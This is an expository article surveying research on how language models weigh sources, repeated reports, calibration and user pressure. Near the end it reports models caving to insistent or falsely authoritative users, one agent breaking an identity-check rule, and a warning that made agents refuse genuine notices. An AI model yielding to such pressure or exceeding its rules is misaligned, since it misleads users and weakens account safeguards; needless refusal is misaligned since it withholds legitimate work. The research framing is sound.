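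### Two witnesses

Suppose a witness to a hit-and-run says the car was red. Witnesses like this one say "red" 80% of the time if the car was red and 20% of the time if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A detective who thought there was a 50% chance the car was red should now think there is an 80% chance.

A second, equally reliable witness also says "red". If she saw the car herself, the two ratios multiply to 16, and the detective's belief should rise to 94%. If she is repeating what the first witness told her, she would have said "red" whatever the car's colour, so the belief should stay at 80%.

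Often the detective won't know whether the second witness copied the first. If there is an even chance that she did, she will agree with him 90% of the time if he is right and 60% of the time if he is wrong. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the detective's belief that the car was red rises to 86%. If she had said that the car wasn't red, the detective would know that she hadn't copied, and the two statements would cancel out.

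In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a partly reliable witness either reports the truth or speaks at random, and the listener doesn't know which. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a random speaker says "red" a third of the time, the witness says "red" with probability 2/3 if the car was red and 1/6 if it wasn't, so the ratio is again 4. Independent agreement is also evidence that the witnesses are truthful. The first statement raises the probability that the first witness is truthful from 50% to 60%, and an independent second statement raises it to 71%, while a copied one leaves it at 60%.

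### What convinced models in 2024

Early tests found that models paid little attention to signs of reliability. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave GPT-4 and four other models pairs of web passages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and counted how often the model's answer followed each passage. Adding scientific references to a passage did not make it more convincing, but adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question helped a lot. The models did not see the web addresses, so the study tested signs of credibility within the text, not the effect of who had published it.

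Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer controversial questions from a single web page, with or without a machine-written background check on the publisher. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the one written with the check 165 times, the other one 26 times, and neither 29 times. They also found the answers written with checks less misleading, so the checks were useful even though they were incomplete. A background check has its own sources, which may need checking too. Schlichtkrull accepts that this regress has no end, so a check can help only readers who already trust something.

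### An encyclopedia against a conspiracy text

In Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, the differences between sources are hard to miss. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site, and each document carried a matching web address. The least trustworthy were rambling, conspiratorial texts with no known source. The prompts warned the models to disregard untrustworthy documents in three tasks:

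- **Abstaining.** Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Choosing.** A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one's.
- **Summarising.** The model should write a factual summary without using facts that appear only in the unreliable document.

The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy document was a conspiratorial text. In the last two tasks, the reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

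| Model | Abstaining | Choosing | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's figure over the conspiracy text's, but it repeated the conspiracy text's figure every time there was no alternative. Most of these models hardly ever abstained, which requires deciding that a source is too poor to use at all, not just ranking it below another.

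All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to treat fan fiction "with caution", then wrote that the agency might run a Climate Resilience Grant Program, which existed only in the fan fiction.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted contradictory details such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which counted as a failure. When asked why, it usually explained that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy. A cautious person might also decline to answer for that reason, but the model had been told to disregard the weaker source.

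### Misjudging a source and failing to apply the judgment

Real news sites differ less starkly in reliability than Britannica and a conspiracy text do. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models on 132 real news sites, using a benchmark called Learn2Discern. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and newer ones have since replaced them all. The researchers measured each site's reliability with a score that combines several existing rating systems.

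Each trial began with a question that had a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, the researchers told it that a particular site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The researchers then compared the size of the change in the model's answer with the site's reliability and popularity.

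A site's popularity affected how far it moved the model more than its reliability did, but both effects were small. The correlation was 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability, where 1 would mean that more popular or more reliable sites always moved the model further. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable one moved the model further in only 51% or 52% of comparisons. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but not at favouring reliable sites.

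A model could fail this test by misjudging which sites are reliable, or by judging them well but not applying that judgment. To distinguish between these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the established ones at 0.41, so their judgment was moderately good. With this prompt, the movement in their answers correlated at 0.09 with the sites' established reliability and at 0.46 with the models' own ratings.

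Both failures matter, because even a model that applied ratings of this quality perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.4 with established reliability, and these models fell far short of that. The 0.46 may overstate how well the models applied their judgment, because they rated each site while seeing its claim. Finding a claim plausible could have led a model both to give the site a better rating and to move further towards the claim.

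Another limitation of the experiment is that the researchers gave false figures to good and bad sites alike, so a model lost no accuracy by ignoring the site. The low scores show that models depart from a sensible norm, which most of the 299 American users in an accompanying survey endorsed, but not how many errors this causes in practice.

### Repeated claims

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined what happens when a less trusted source repeats itself. The study gave 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. It attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts, and government agencies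 ranked first overall.

Schuster and colleagues don't present this ranking as correct. They mention a counterexample, a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

They then set a government agency against social media and repeated the social media claim in different ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
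|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Repeating the table in either way made every model favour social media over the government agency. When the table appeared only once, the models kept their original preference even if the table named two accounts, so they were responding mainly to repeated text. An account that posts the same table twice is still only one source, so the second row should show no change. The first and third rows describe the same evidence, so their changes should match, but the right size depends on whether the two accounts are independent, which isn't stated in the prompt.

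*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports a similar effect. Splitting the same content into separate records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate records reduced it by 9 to 32 points.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a copy of Gemma 3 4B so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the same probabilities as the original model gave when the table appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6, while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the government. But a model that learns to ignore repeated text might also ignore a second witness who happens to use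 the same words.

### Copied news

News readers often see copied articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used software to search 200,000 English-language articles and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is probably higher, since the sample left out most of the articles in the collection and the software missed every copy that a language model had reworded. Of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, such as pages that shared a login notice.

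The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often the models accepted them.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
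| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models had no way to distinguish these claims from true claims about invented people, and they accepted both about equally often. The percentages therefore measure how readily the models accepted the reports, not how well they detected lies.

Metales and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note most consistently. However, the model responded too strongly. Three copies of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, and a fall to zero looks more like blanket scepticism. Part of the drop comes from making the model choose between "true" and "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the single reports and answered "unsure" to the rest and to every claim that came with the note.

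Another approach is to remove the copies before the model sees them. On about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims, this reduced phi4's acceptance of copied lies from around 60% to 9%. A second detector, which finds reworded copies by comparing the names in the articles, reduced acceptance of those to 14%. But neither detector can catch outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately.

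Counting each source once is also too crude when reports only partly depend on each other. A journalist who interviews the same official on three days learns more than from one interview, but less than from interviewing three officials. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which each source sends several imperfect reports and the prompt states every relevant probability. In one version, three agreeing reports from a single source are equivalent to 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64 and GPT-6 Luna 0.67. When the three reports were pure copies, Haiku still counted them as 2.91.

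Telling Opus and Sol to count each source only once made them less accurate when a source's reports were independent, because both models followed the instruction. Their performance without it shows that the best current models can do the calculation when told how the reports are related. Newspaper readers usually have to work out how reports are related themselves.

Sources can also share errors with the model that reads them. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopt a source's error more often when they already found it plausible. If the model and a website both got a false date from the same encyclopedia, the website's agreement shouldn't make the model more confident.

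### Swapping the track records

Zhang and colleagues tested reliability and independence in the same 500 invented scenarios. In one test, they swapped the records of two sources, one of which had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. On questions with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time does no better than guessing, so a reader who knows nothing else should believe the source with the better record.

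The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show how many percentage points the model's choices shifted when the researchers swapped the records and when they changed whether the reports came from separate observations or a shared one.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
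| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models recognise the better source, but they differ widely in how far they follow it. GPT-6 Sol ranks first for the records and second to last for independence, and GPT-5.4's rankings are the reverse.

However, GPT-6 Sol does respond to independence in a more direct test, where two speakers made the same claim based either on the same observation or on separate ones. Changing whether the observations were separate shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. The 0.7 figure comes from scenarios in which the sources' records and the quality of the evidence also varied. If GPT-6 Sol lets the records decide whenever they differ, independence can't change its choice in those scenarios. The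 benchmark measures only which side a model takes, so a change in its confidence wouldn't show up.

Some models came close to treating copies correctly. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation shifted them by 5.7. Giving the second speaker a separate observation instead shifted them by a further 58.7 points. This roughly matches the correct response in the two-witness example. It is also much better than the older Qwen models did with repeated tables, although the scenarios stated who had observed what and the tables did not.

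A model can identify the better source without recalling both records exactly. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time, but recalled both sources' exact scores only 54.5% of the time. It never identified equal records as equal.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. They repeated the relevant facts in the prompt, first as prose and then as a ledger arranged by source, and finally added a rule for weighing evidence. The table shows how swapping the records affected the two larger models.

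| Prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts restated as a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighing rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped even though the prompt already contained them, so part of the problem was that the models didn't use the records when choosing. The ledger was little better than prose. The rule made the largest difference, which shows that the models can follow the principle, but they might not apply it without being told how to weigh evidence. The records' effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was always less than one point, but the rule increased the effect of whether reports were independent from 36.2 points to 58.2.

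### Whether a source's identity should matter

These experiments assume that a model should trust some sources more than others. An old objection is that this judges the speaker instead of the argument. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and readers who discount an argument because of its author treat that author unfairly and may miss a good argument. Relying on names also rewards people who falsely use a trusted one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the text confirms the claim.

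In Bayesian terms, when readers can't check a statement, its likelihood ratio depends on who made it. A detective who ignores who the witnesses are still has to weigh their statements, and ends up giving a careful observer the same weight as a habitual liar.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) compares two rival sets of rules for how AI systems should treat sources. Under the "Platonic" position, a model should by default assess the reasoning and evidence and ignore the source. The "Liberal" position allows a model to consider the source if it does so openly, by rules that people can challenge, and in the same way for every side. Loi defends the Liberal position but thinks current models follow neither.

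The evidence comes partly from a study in which Loi kept arguments the same and changed the name attached to them. GPT-6 Sol rated their strength from 0 to 1:

| Argument about US AI policy | Attributed to College Republicans | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group |
|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A likely explanation is that the model marked down the national-security argument because it seemed an odd thing for an anti-war group to say. A general preference for one group can't explain the result, because the group's name made a large difference to only one argument. GPT-4o showed much smaller effects of this kind.

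A source's unexpected position can make its argument more or less credible. If an anti-war group really argues for military AI, its argument may deserve extra weight, just as a sales assistant on commission is more believable when recommending a cheap phone. But the mismatch may also mean that someone has attributed the argument to the wrong source. In an earlier set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned in both ways when rating arguments about Germany's constitutional limit on public debt. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to a Social Democratic leader, because the position didn't fit her party. It raised its rating of an argument for reform from 0.65 to 0.75 when that argument was attributed to a fiscal conservative, because his change of mind suggested that the reasons must be strong. It gave no rule for deciding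 when a surprising position should raise or lower a rating. The model rated all the versions in one conversation, so their order may also have affected the scores.

Loi's remedy is to separate three questions: whether the reasoning is good, whether the source is credible on this subject, and whether the source really said it. For example, someone might argue that a town should build a solar plant because it would cost £2 million and the alternative £3 million. Whether that person is an independent engineer or the plant's builder should affect how far a reader believes the £2 million figure, but not whether the reader accepts that £2 million is less than £3 million.

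A defender of the Platonic position could accept all this and write it into the rules in advance. Loi replies that nobody can list every case, because what people and institutions stand to lose by breaking with their own side varies too much. That is probably true, but a model left to decide for itself may rely on a stereotype when it guesses what a group would normally say. Loi therefore requires the model to base these guesses on the group's documented positions. A simpler compromise would let a source's name change a model's confidence but not its verdict.

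Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. GPT-6 Sol had to rate the strength of an argument, and the Platonic answer seems right for that task because the words were identical. If the task had been to judge whether the conclusion was true, and the argument had relied on facts the model couldn't check, ignoring the source would have discarded evidence.

Loi also holds that the source adds nothing when a reader can inspect the evidence directly. This is true of a mathematical proof, which contains everything needed to judge it, but a reader who has checked the advocate's three favourable results out of ten still needs to know who chose them.

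## How sure to be about an item's origin

A reader often can't find out for certain how an item was produced, and the most useful answer is then a set of probabilities. Shown a photograph of a half-empty rally, for example, a model might answer that it is 70% likely that someone cropped out the rest of the crowd, 20% likely that someone staged the scene, and 10% likely that the caption is right. (The possibilities must not overlap, so somebody has to decide beforehand how to count a staged photograph that was also cropped.)

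A model is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many photographs whose real history somebody later established.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades such answers:

B = Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to each possibility, o is 1 for the one that turned out to be true and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores 2. For the last column of the table, we assume that 70% of pictures like this one were cropped, 20% were staged and 10% were as captioned.

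| Answer (cropped, staged, as captioned) | Score if cropped | Score if staged | Score if as captioned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Claiming certainty that the picture was cropped gives the best score when it was, but the penalties in the other 30% of cases outweigh the gain. No answer scores better on average than giving the true shares. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, because it gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

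A model that gave 70%, 20% and 10% for every picture in this collection would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which pictures to believe. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes a related point about expected calibration error, a common measure that groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Models can have the same calibration error even if they differ in how well they discriminate and in which direction they are biased.

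### Discernment and readiness to doubt

Signal detection theory, which came out of research on perception, separates these two properties. It assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of being fake, and that fakes give a stronger impression on average. The reader doubts an item when that impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference in average strength of impression between fake and genuine items, in standard deviations.

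Both can be estimated from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of fakes that the reader doubts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of genuine items that the reader doubts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means that the reader doubts readily, and a positive c that the reader doubts reluctantly. Suppose four readers each judge 100 fakes and 100 genuine items:

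| Reader | Fakes doubted | Genuine items doubted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Doubts readily | 98 | 50 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Leans neither way | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Doubts reluctantly | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

(Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so the first row uses a standard correction that moves them slightly inwards.)

The first reader catches every fake by calling everything fake, which takes no ability to tell fakes from genuine items. This reader would still come first on a test made up only of fakes, which is why blanket scepticism is easy to mistake for skill. The other three are about equally good at telling fakes from genuine items, although one catches nearly twice as many fakes as another.

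The best criterion depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one item in 100 is fake, only 2% of the items the ready doubter rejects are fakes, compared with 20% of those the reluctant doubter rejects.

A model can be better at distinguishing items by origin than its verdicts suggest. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. None of them identified more than 16% of the AI messages. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds fairly well. Their AUC, the chance that a random AI message is rated more AI-like than a random human one, was 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. Opus's problem was its threshold for calling a message AI-written, more than its ability to tell the two kinds apart. GPT-5.4-mini's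 AUC was 0.20 to 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like, which a different threshold would not fix.

### Warnings that move only the criterion

Telling a model to be careful often changes its overall level of doubt but not which items it doubts most. In *Beyond Belief* (October 2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues had three fairly small models rate the credibility of AI-generated news items and genuine official information. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the messages they added to the prompt shifted the criterion by about 0.3 and the AUC by less than 0.005. One of the three was a control message unrelated to misinformation.

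This part of the study provides little evidence about detecting falsehoods, because an audit of 150 generated items found none that was verifiably false. A second part used 196 notices that were false by design, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. The models worked as agents and could make payments or submit passwords. With a short warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on fewer of the false notices (7%, down from 29%) but also fewer of the genuine ones (48%, down from 89%).

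If we count acting on a genuine notice as a hit, those rates give a d′ of 1.8 without the warning and 1.4 with it, while c rises from −0.3 to 0.8. So Gemini mostly became less willing to act on any notice. The warning also lowers d′ for the three other models whose behaviour it clearly changed, though rates close to 100% make these estimates rough. Oddly, the warning improved discrimination in the models' credibility ratings, so some of that improvement didn't carry over to their actions.

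Kanaan and colleagues also found that harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when they did not ask models for a credibility rating. A test that always asks for a rating first will therefore make models look safer than they are when nobody asks.

A briefing that explains the strategies behind misinformation can help a model more than a prompt that stresses accuracy. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested both on GPT-4o-mini, which answered as simulated American adults and judged claims about events after its training data ended. The briefing raised its AUC from 0.68 to about 0.81, while the accuracy prompt left it at 0.67. All the false claims were AI-generated, so the gain may be smaller on falsehoods that people wrote.

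### Models under pressure from a user

The same framework can show whether a model that changes its answer is responding to a good correction or just giving way to the user. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on questions about law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. It kept only questions that a model answered the same way every time, up to 150 that it got right and 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the questions the model had got right, and for the correct answer to those it had got wrong. Giving way to a correct user counts as a hit, and giving way to a mistaken one counts as a false alarm.

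The users disagreed, repeated themselves, claimed expertise ("I work in this field") or named a textbook, but never gave an argument. In a control condition, they only asked the model to double-check. The whole study used about 23,000 conversations with the standard prompt.

| Model | Gave way to a mistaken user | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
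| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too near the ceiling to estimate |

All the models except the GPT-6 pair accepted at least 79% of the correct answers. That figure alone would make them look good at accepting correction.

Five of the seven models were more likely to give way when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four of them became worse at telling when the user was right. This result is worse than it first appears, because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that knew the literature could have used the citation as a clue. More forceful wording had little effect, except that it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

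The d′ values may overstate how well the models recognise a correct answer. Users were right only about questions that the model had consistently got wrong, and those were probably harder. A model that defers to users more readily on hard questions would get a positive d′ even if it couldn't recognise a correct answer. Having users push a second wrong answer on the same hard questions would show how much this raises d′.

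Basta and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to treat insistence and claimed expertise only as reasons to re-check. With this prompt, Llama gave way to 11% of mistaken users who claimed authority, down from 97%, and to 38% of correct ones, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna gave way less often to both kinds of user and became no better at telling them apart. The prompt lowered trust in both sound and unsound messages, as the checklist for impossible statistics did.

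Whether a model gave in on answers didn't predict whether it would give in on actions. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system note confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672, mostly after the user claimed authority. The agents had a clear rule and a trustworthy record to check, and neither exists for most photographs and headlines.

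### Likelihood ratios instead of verdicts

Forensic scientists can report how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion and let the court decide whether that is enough. For example, an examiner can report a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of alteration instead of telling the court that a photograph is altered. The court combines this ratio with everything else it knows, such as who had the camera and who stood to gain, which the examiner may not know and is not there to judge. Many examiners still give plain conclusions, however.

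The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, scores a set of reported ratios against cases with known answers. Writing LR for the reported ratio, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the altered pictures + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the unaltered ones]

Lower is better. An examiner who always reports a ratio of 1, which tells the court nothing, scores exactly 1.

Suppose a test points to alteration in 90% of altered pictures and 10% of unaltered ones. The correct ratio is 9 when the test points to alteration and 1/9 when it doesn't. The table shows how examiners would score if they all used this test but described its strength differently.

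| Ratio reported when the test points to alteration | Ratio reported otherwise | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1.33 |

All the examiners except the first are right equally often. But the one who reports 1,000 does no better than the one who reports nothing, and the one who reports 10,000 does worse, because a confident mistake carries such a large penalty.

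This practice transfers to models where somebody can collect examples of both kinds. No such collection exists for newspaper headlines, but for pictures a developer can take thousands with known histories, send them through the usual apps, run a detector on them, and count how often each score comes up for altered and unaltered ones. The detector can then report the ratio of the two frequencies. The ratio holds only for pictures like those in the collection, so a new image generator may make it wrong.

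Missing base rates are a separate obstacle. A likelihood ratio of 9 makes alteration 90% likely if half of such pictures are altered, but only 8% likely if one in 100 is. Nobody knows the share for most kinds of picture. Fact-checkers' archives can't supply it, since they hold pictures somebody already found suspicious. A model that calls a photograph "70% likely to be cropped" has therefore assumed a base rate, whether or not it mentions one. Giving the ratio and the assumed base rate separately would be more useful.

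Models may misuse a base rate even when the prompt states it. Laubrock told six open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, that either 20% or 80% of the texts in a study were AI-generated. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that any given text is AI-generated by 16. The models changed their odds by less than this before post-training, and most changed them by more after it. Software can multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio exactly, so there is a good case for asking the model only for the likelihood ratio.

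### "You learned" and "someone said"

Even a short phrase like "someone said" gives a reader some idea of where information came from. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) measured how much this wording changes the probabilities models give. Each short description of a scene came with a statement to judge, a sentence that makes the statement more likely, and another that makes it less likely. Models judged the statement's probability without either sentence and then, in separate conversations, with one of them added. The added sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

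Jhang ran 15 configurations, a few of which were the same model with different settings or access. When they "learned" the sentence, each moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. When someone merely said it, 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The table shows six configurations, including the two exceptions.

| Model | Movement when "learned" | Reduction when "someone said" | Share of the movement that remained |
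|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high reasoning effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 | 103% |

The data can't show whether these reductions are too small, because the annotators recorded whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability but not by how much. Jhang therefore makes no claim about the right size.

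The size is hard to fix because the prompt doesn't identify the "someone" who made the remark. Suppose a reader thinks that an anonymous remark is true with probability q, and that a false remark should leave the belief where it was. The share of the movement that remains should then equal q. On this reading, GPT-6.1 Sol treated what "someone said" as true about four times in five. That would be too trusting of rumours on a messaging app, but it may be too suspicious of ordinary people's remarks about what is in front of them.

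Discounting the remark would only have made the models move less far in the same direction, but in the seven configurations for which Jhang reports this comparison, they also moved the wrong way more often. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, did so in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%. In one scene with two college football players, the added sentence was that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when it "learned" this, and raised it to 100% when someone said it. Perhaps the model dismissed the remark as absurd, though that wouldn't explain why its confidence went up. Some reversals are noise, since smaller models often gave answers 8 to 10 points apart when asked the same thing twice.

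The way a model is asked for a probability also affects its answer. When asked for a single number, models often answered 5% or less, or 95% or more, and a model that starts at 100% has no room to move up. Asking Qwen3-8B for five weighted estimates and averaging them cut the share of these extreme answers from 30% to 4%, but the model's answers also moved less, by 10.7 points instead of 18.6. Fewer extreme answers can therefore look like better calibration when the model has only become less responsive to evidence.

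### A grammatical marker of hearsay

Some languages build this distinction into the verb. Turkish has two past-tense endings, traditionally described as *-DI* for events the speaker witnessed and *-mIş* for events the speaker inferred or heard about. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked whether trust in a source also affects the choice of ending. Their sentences always named an outside source, so the speaker had never witnessed the event. One sentence begins "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...", and the less trustworthy version cites the lady next door instead.

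Seventy-five native speakers filled in the missing verb. Among answers with one of the two endings, 68% had *-DI* when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it wasn't. The speakers were evidently marking how committed they were to the claim, as well as how they knew it.

Ten models, mostly small ones adapted to Turkish, did the same task with 200 sentences and three kinds of prompt. The most consistent was Google's Gemma 3 27B. When told to use the past tense, it chose *-DI* for 98% of the trustworthy sources and 85% of the others. Another model, Orbita, shifted in the wrong direction with the first prompt and in the right direction with the second. When the models only had to pick one of two given verbs, most shifted slightly in the right direction, but no model's shift was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

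These results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. Many of the answers were also unusable, so the task measured command of Turkish verb forms along with sensitivity to sources. For example, a model might rate the neighbour as unreliable and still write *-DI* by default.

### Confidence under stronger and weaker evidence

An older experiment measured confidence directly. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions with stronger and weaker versions of the evidence. The stronger version came from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, was detailed instead of general, was recent instead of old, or reported a controlled experiment instead of an eyewitness account.

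Researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways. They asked the model how confident it was, looked at the probabilities it gave to its words, and checked how often its repeated answers agreed. Stronger evidence raised the model's stated confidence and the agreement between its answers, but did not reliably raise the probabilities. So whether a model appears to take account of reliability can depend on which measure a researcher picks.

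When the evidence came from a reputable source or included more detail, the models stated higher confidence and were less accurate, which worsened their calibration. But both versions of the evidence contained the correct answer, so in this test, unlike in life, an anonymous post was as likely to be right as a reputable source. A model that sensibly trusted the reputable source more would therefore be worse calibrated.

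The failure was clearer with false evidence. Kim and colleagues took the worked explanations for a set of school mathematics problems and replaced every sentence with a conflicting one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 8% with no explanation to 2% with the altered ones, while its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%. GPT-4o's confidence appropriately fell, from 92% to 88%, but only 17% of its answers were correct.

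## How to test the skill

Most real documents have no answer key for this kind of test, because nobody can give a full account of how they were produced. For example, a tester might ask a model why a news photograph shows only half of a crowd. To score the answer, the tester needs to know the true reason, but perhaps only the photographer and an editor ever knew it.

Testers can generate evidence by a process they control, edit real items into matched pairs that differ in one feature, or collect old cases whose history came out later.

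### Three kinds of answer key

A tester who generates the evidence knows everything about it, and can often calculate what a reader should believe. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one of the urns, without knowing which, and another participant reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. If each urn has a share p of its main colour and the participant reports truthfully with probability q, a report of "red" has a likelihood ratio of

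(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) ÷ ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))

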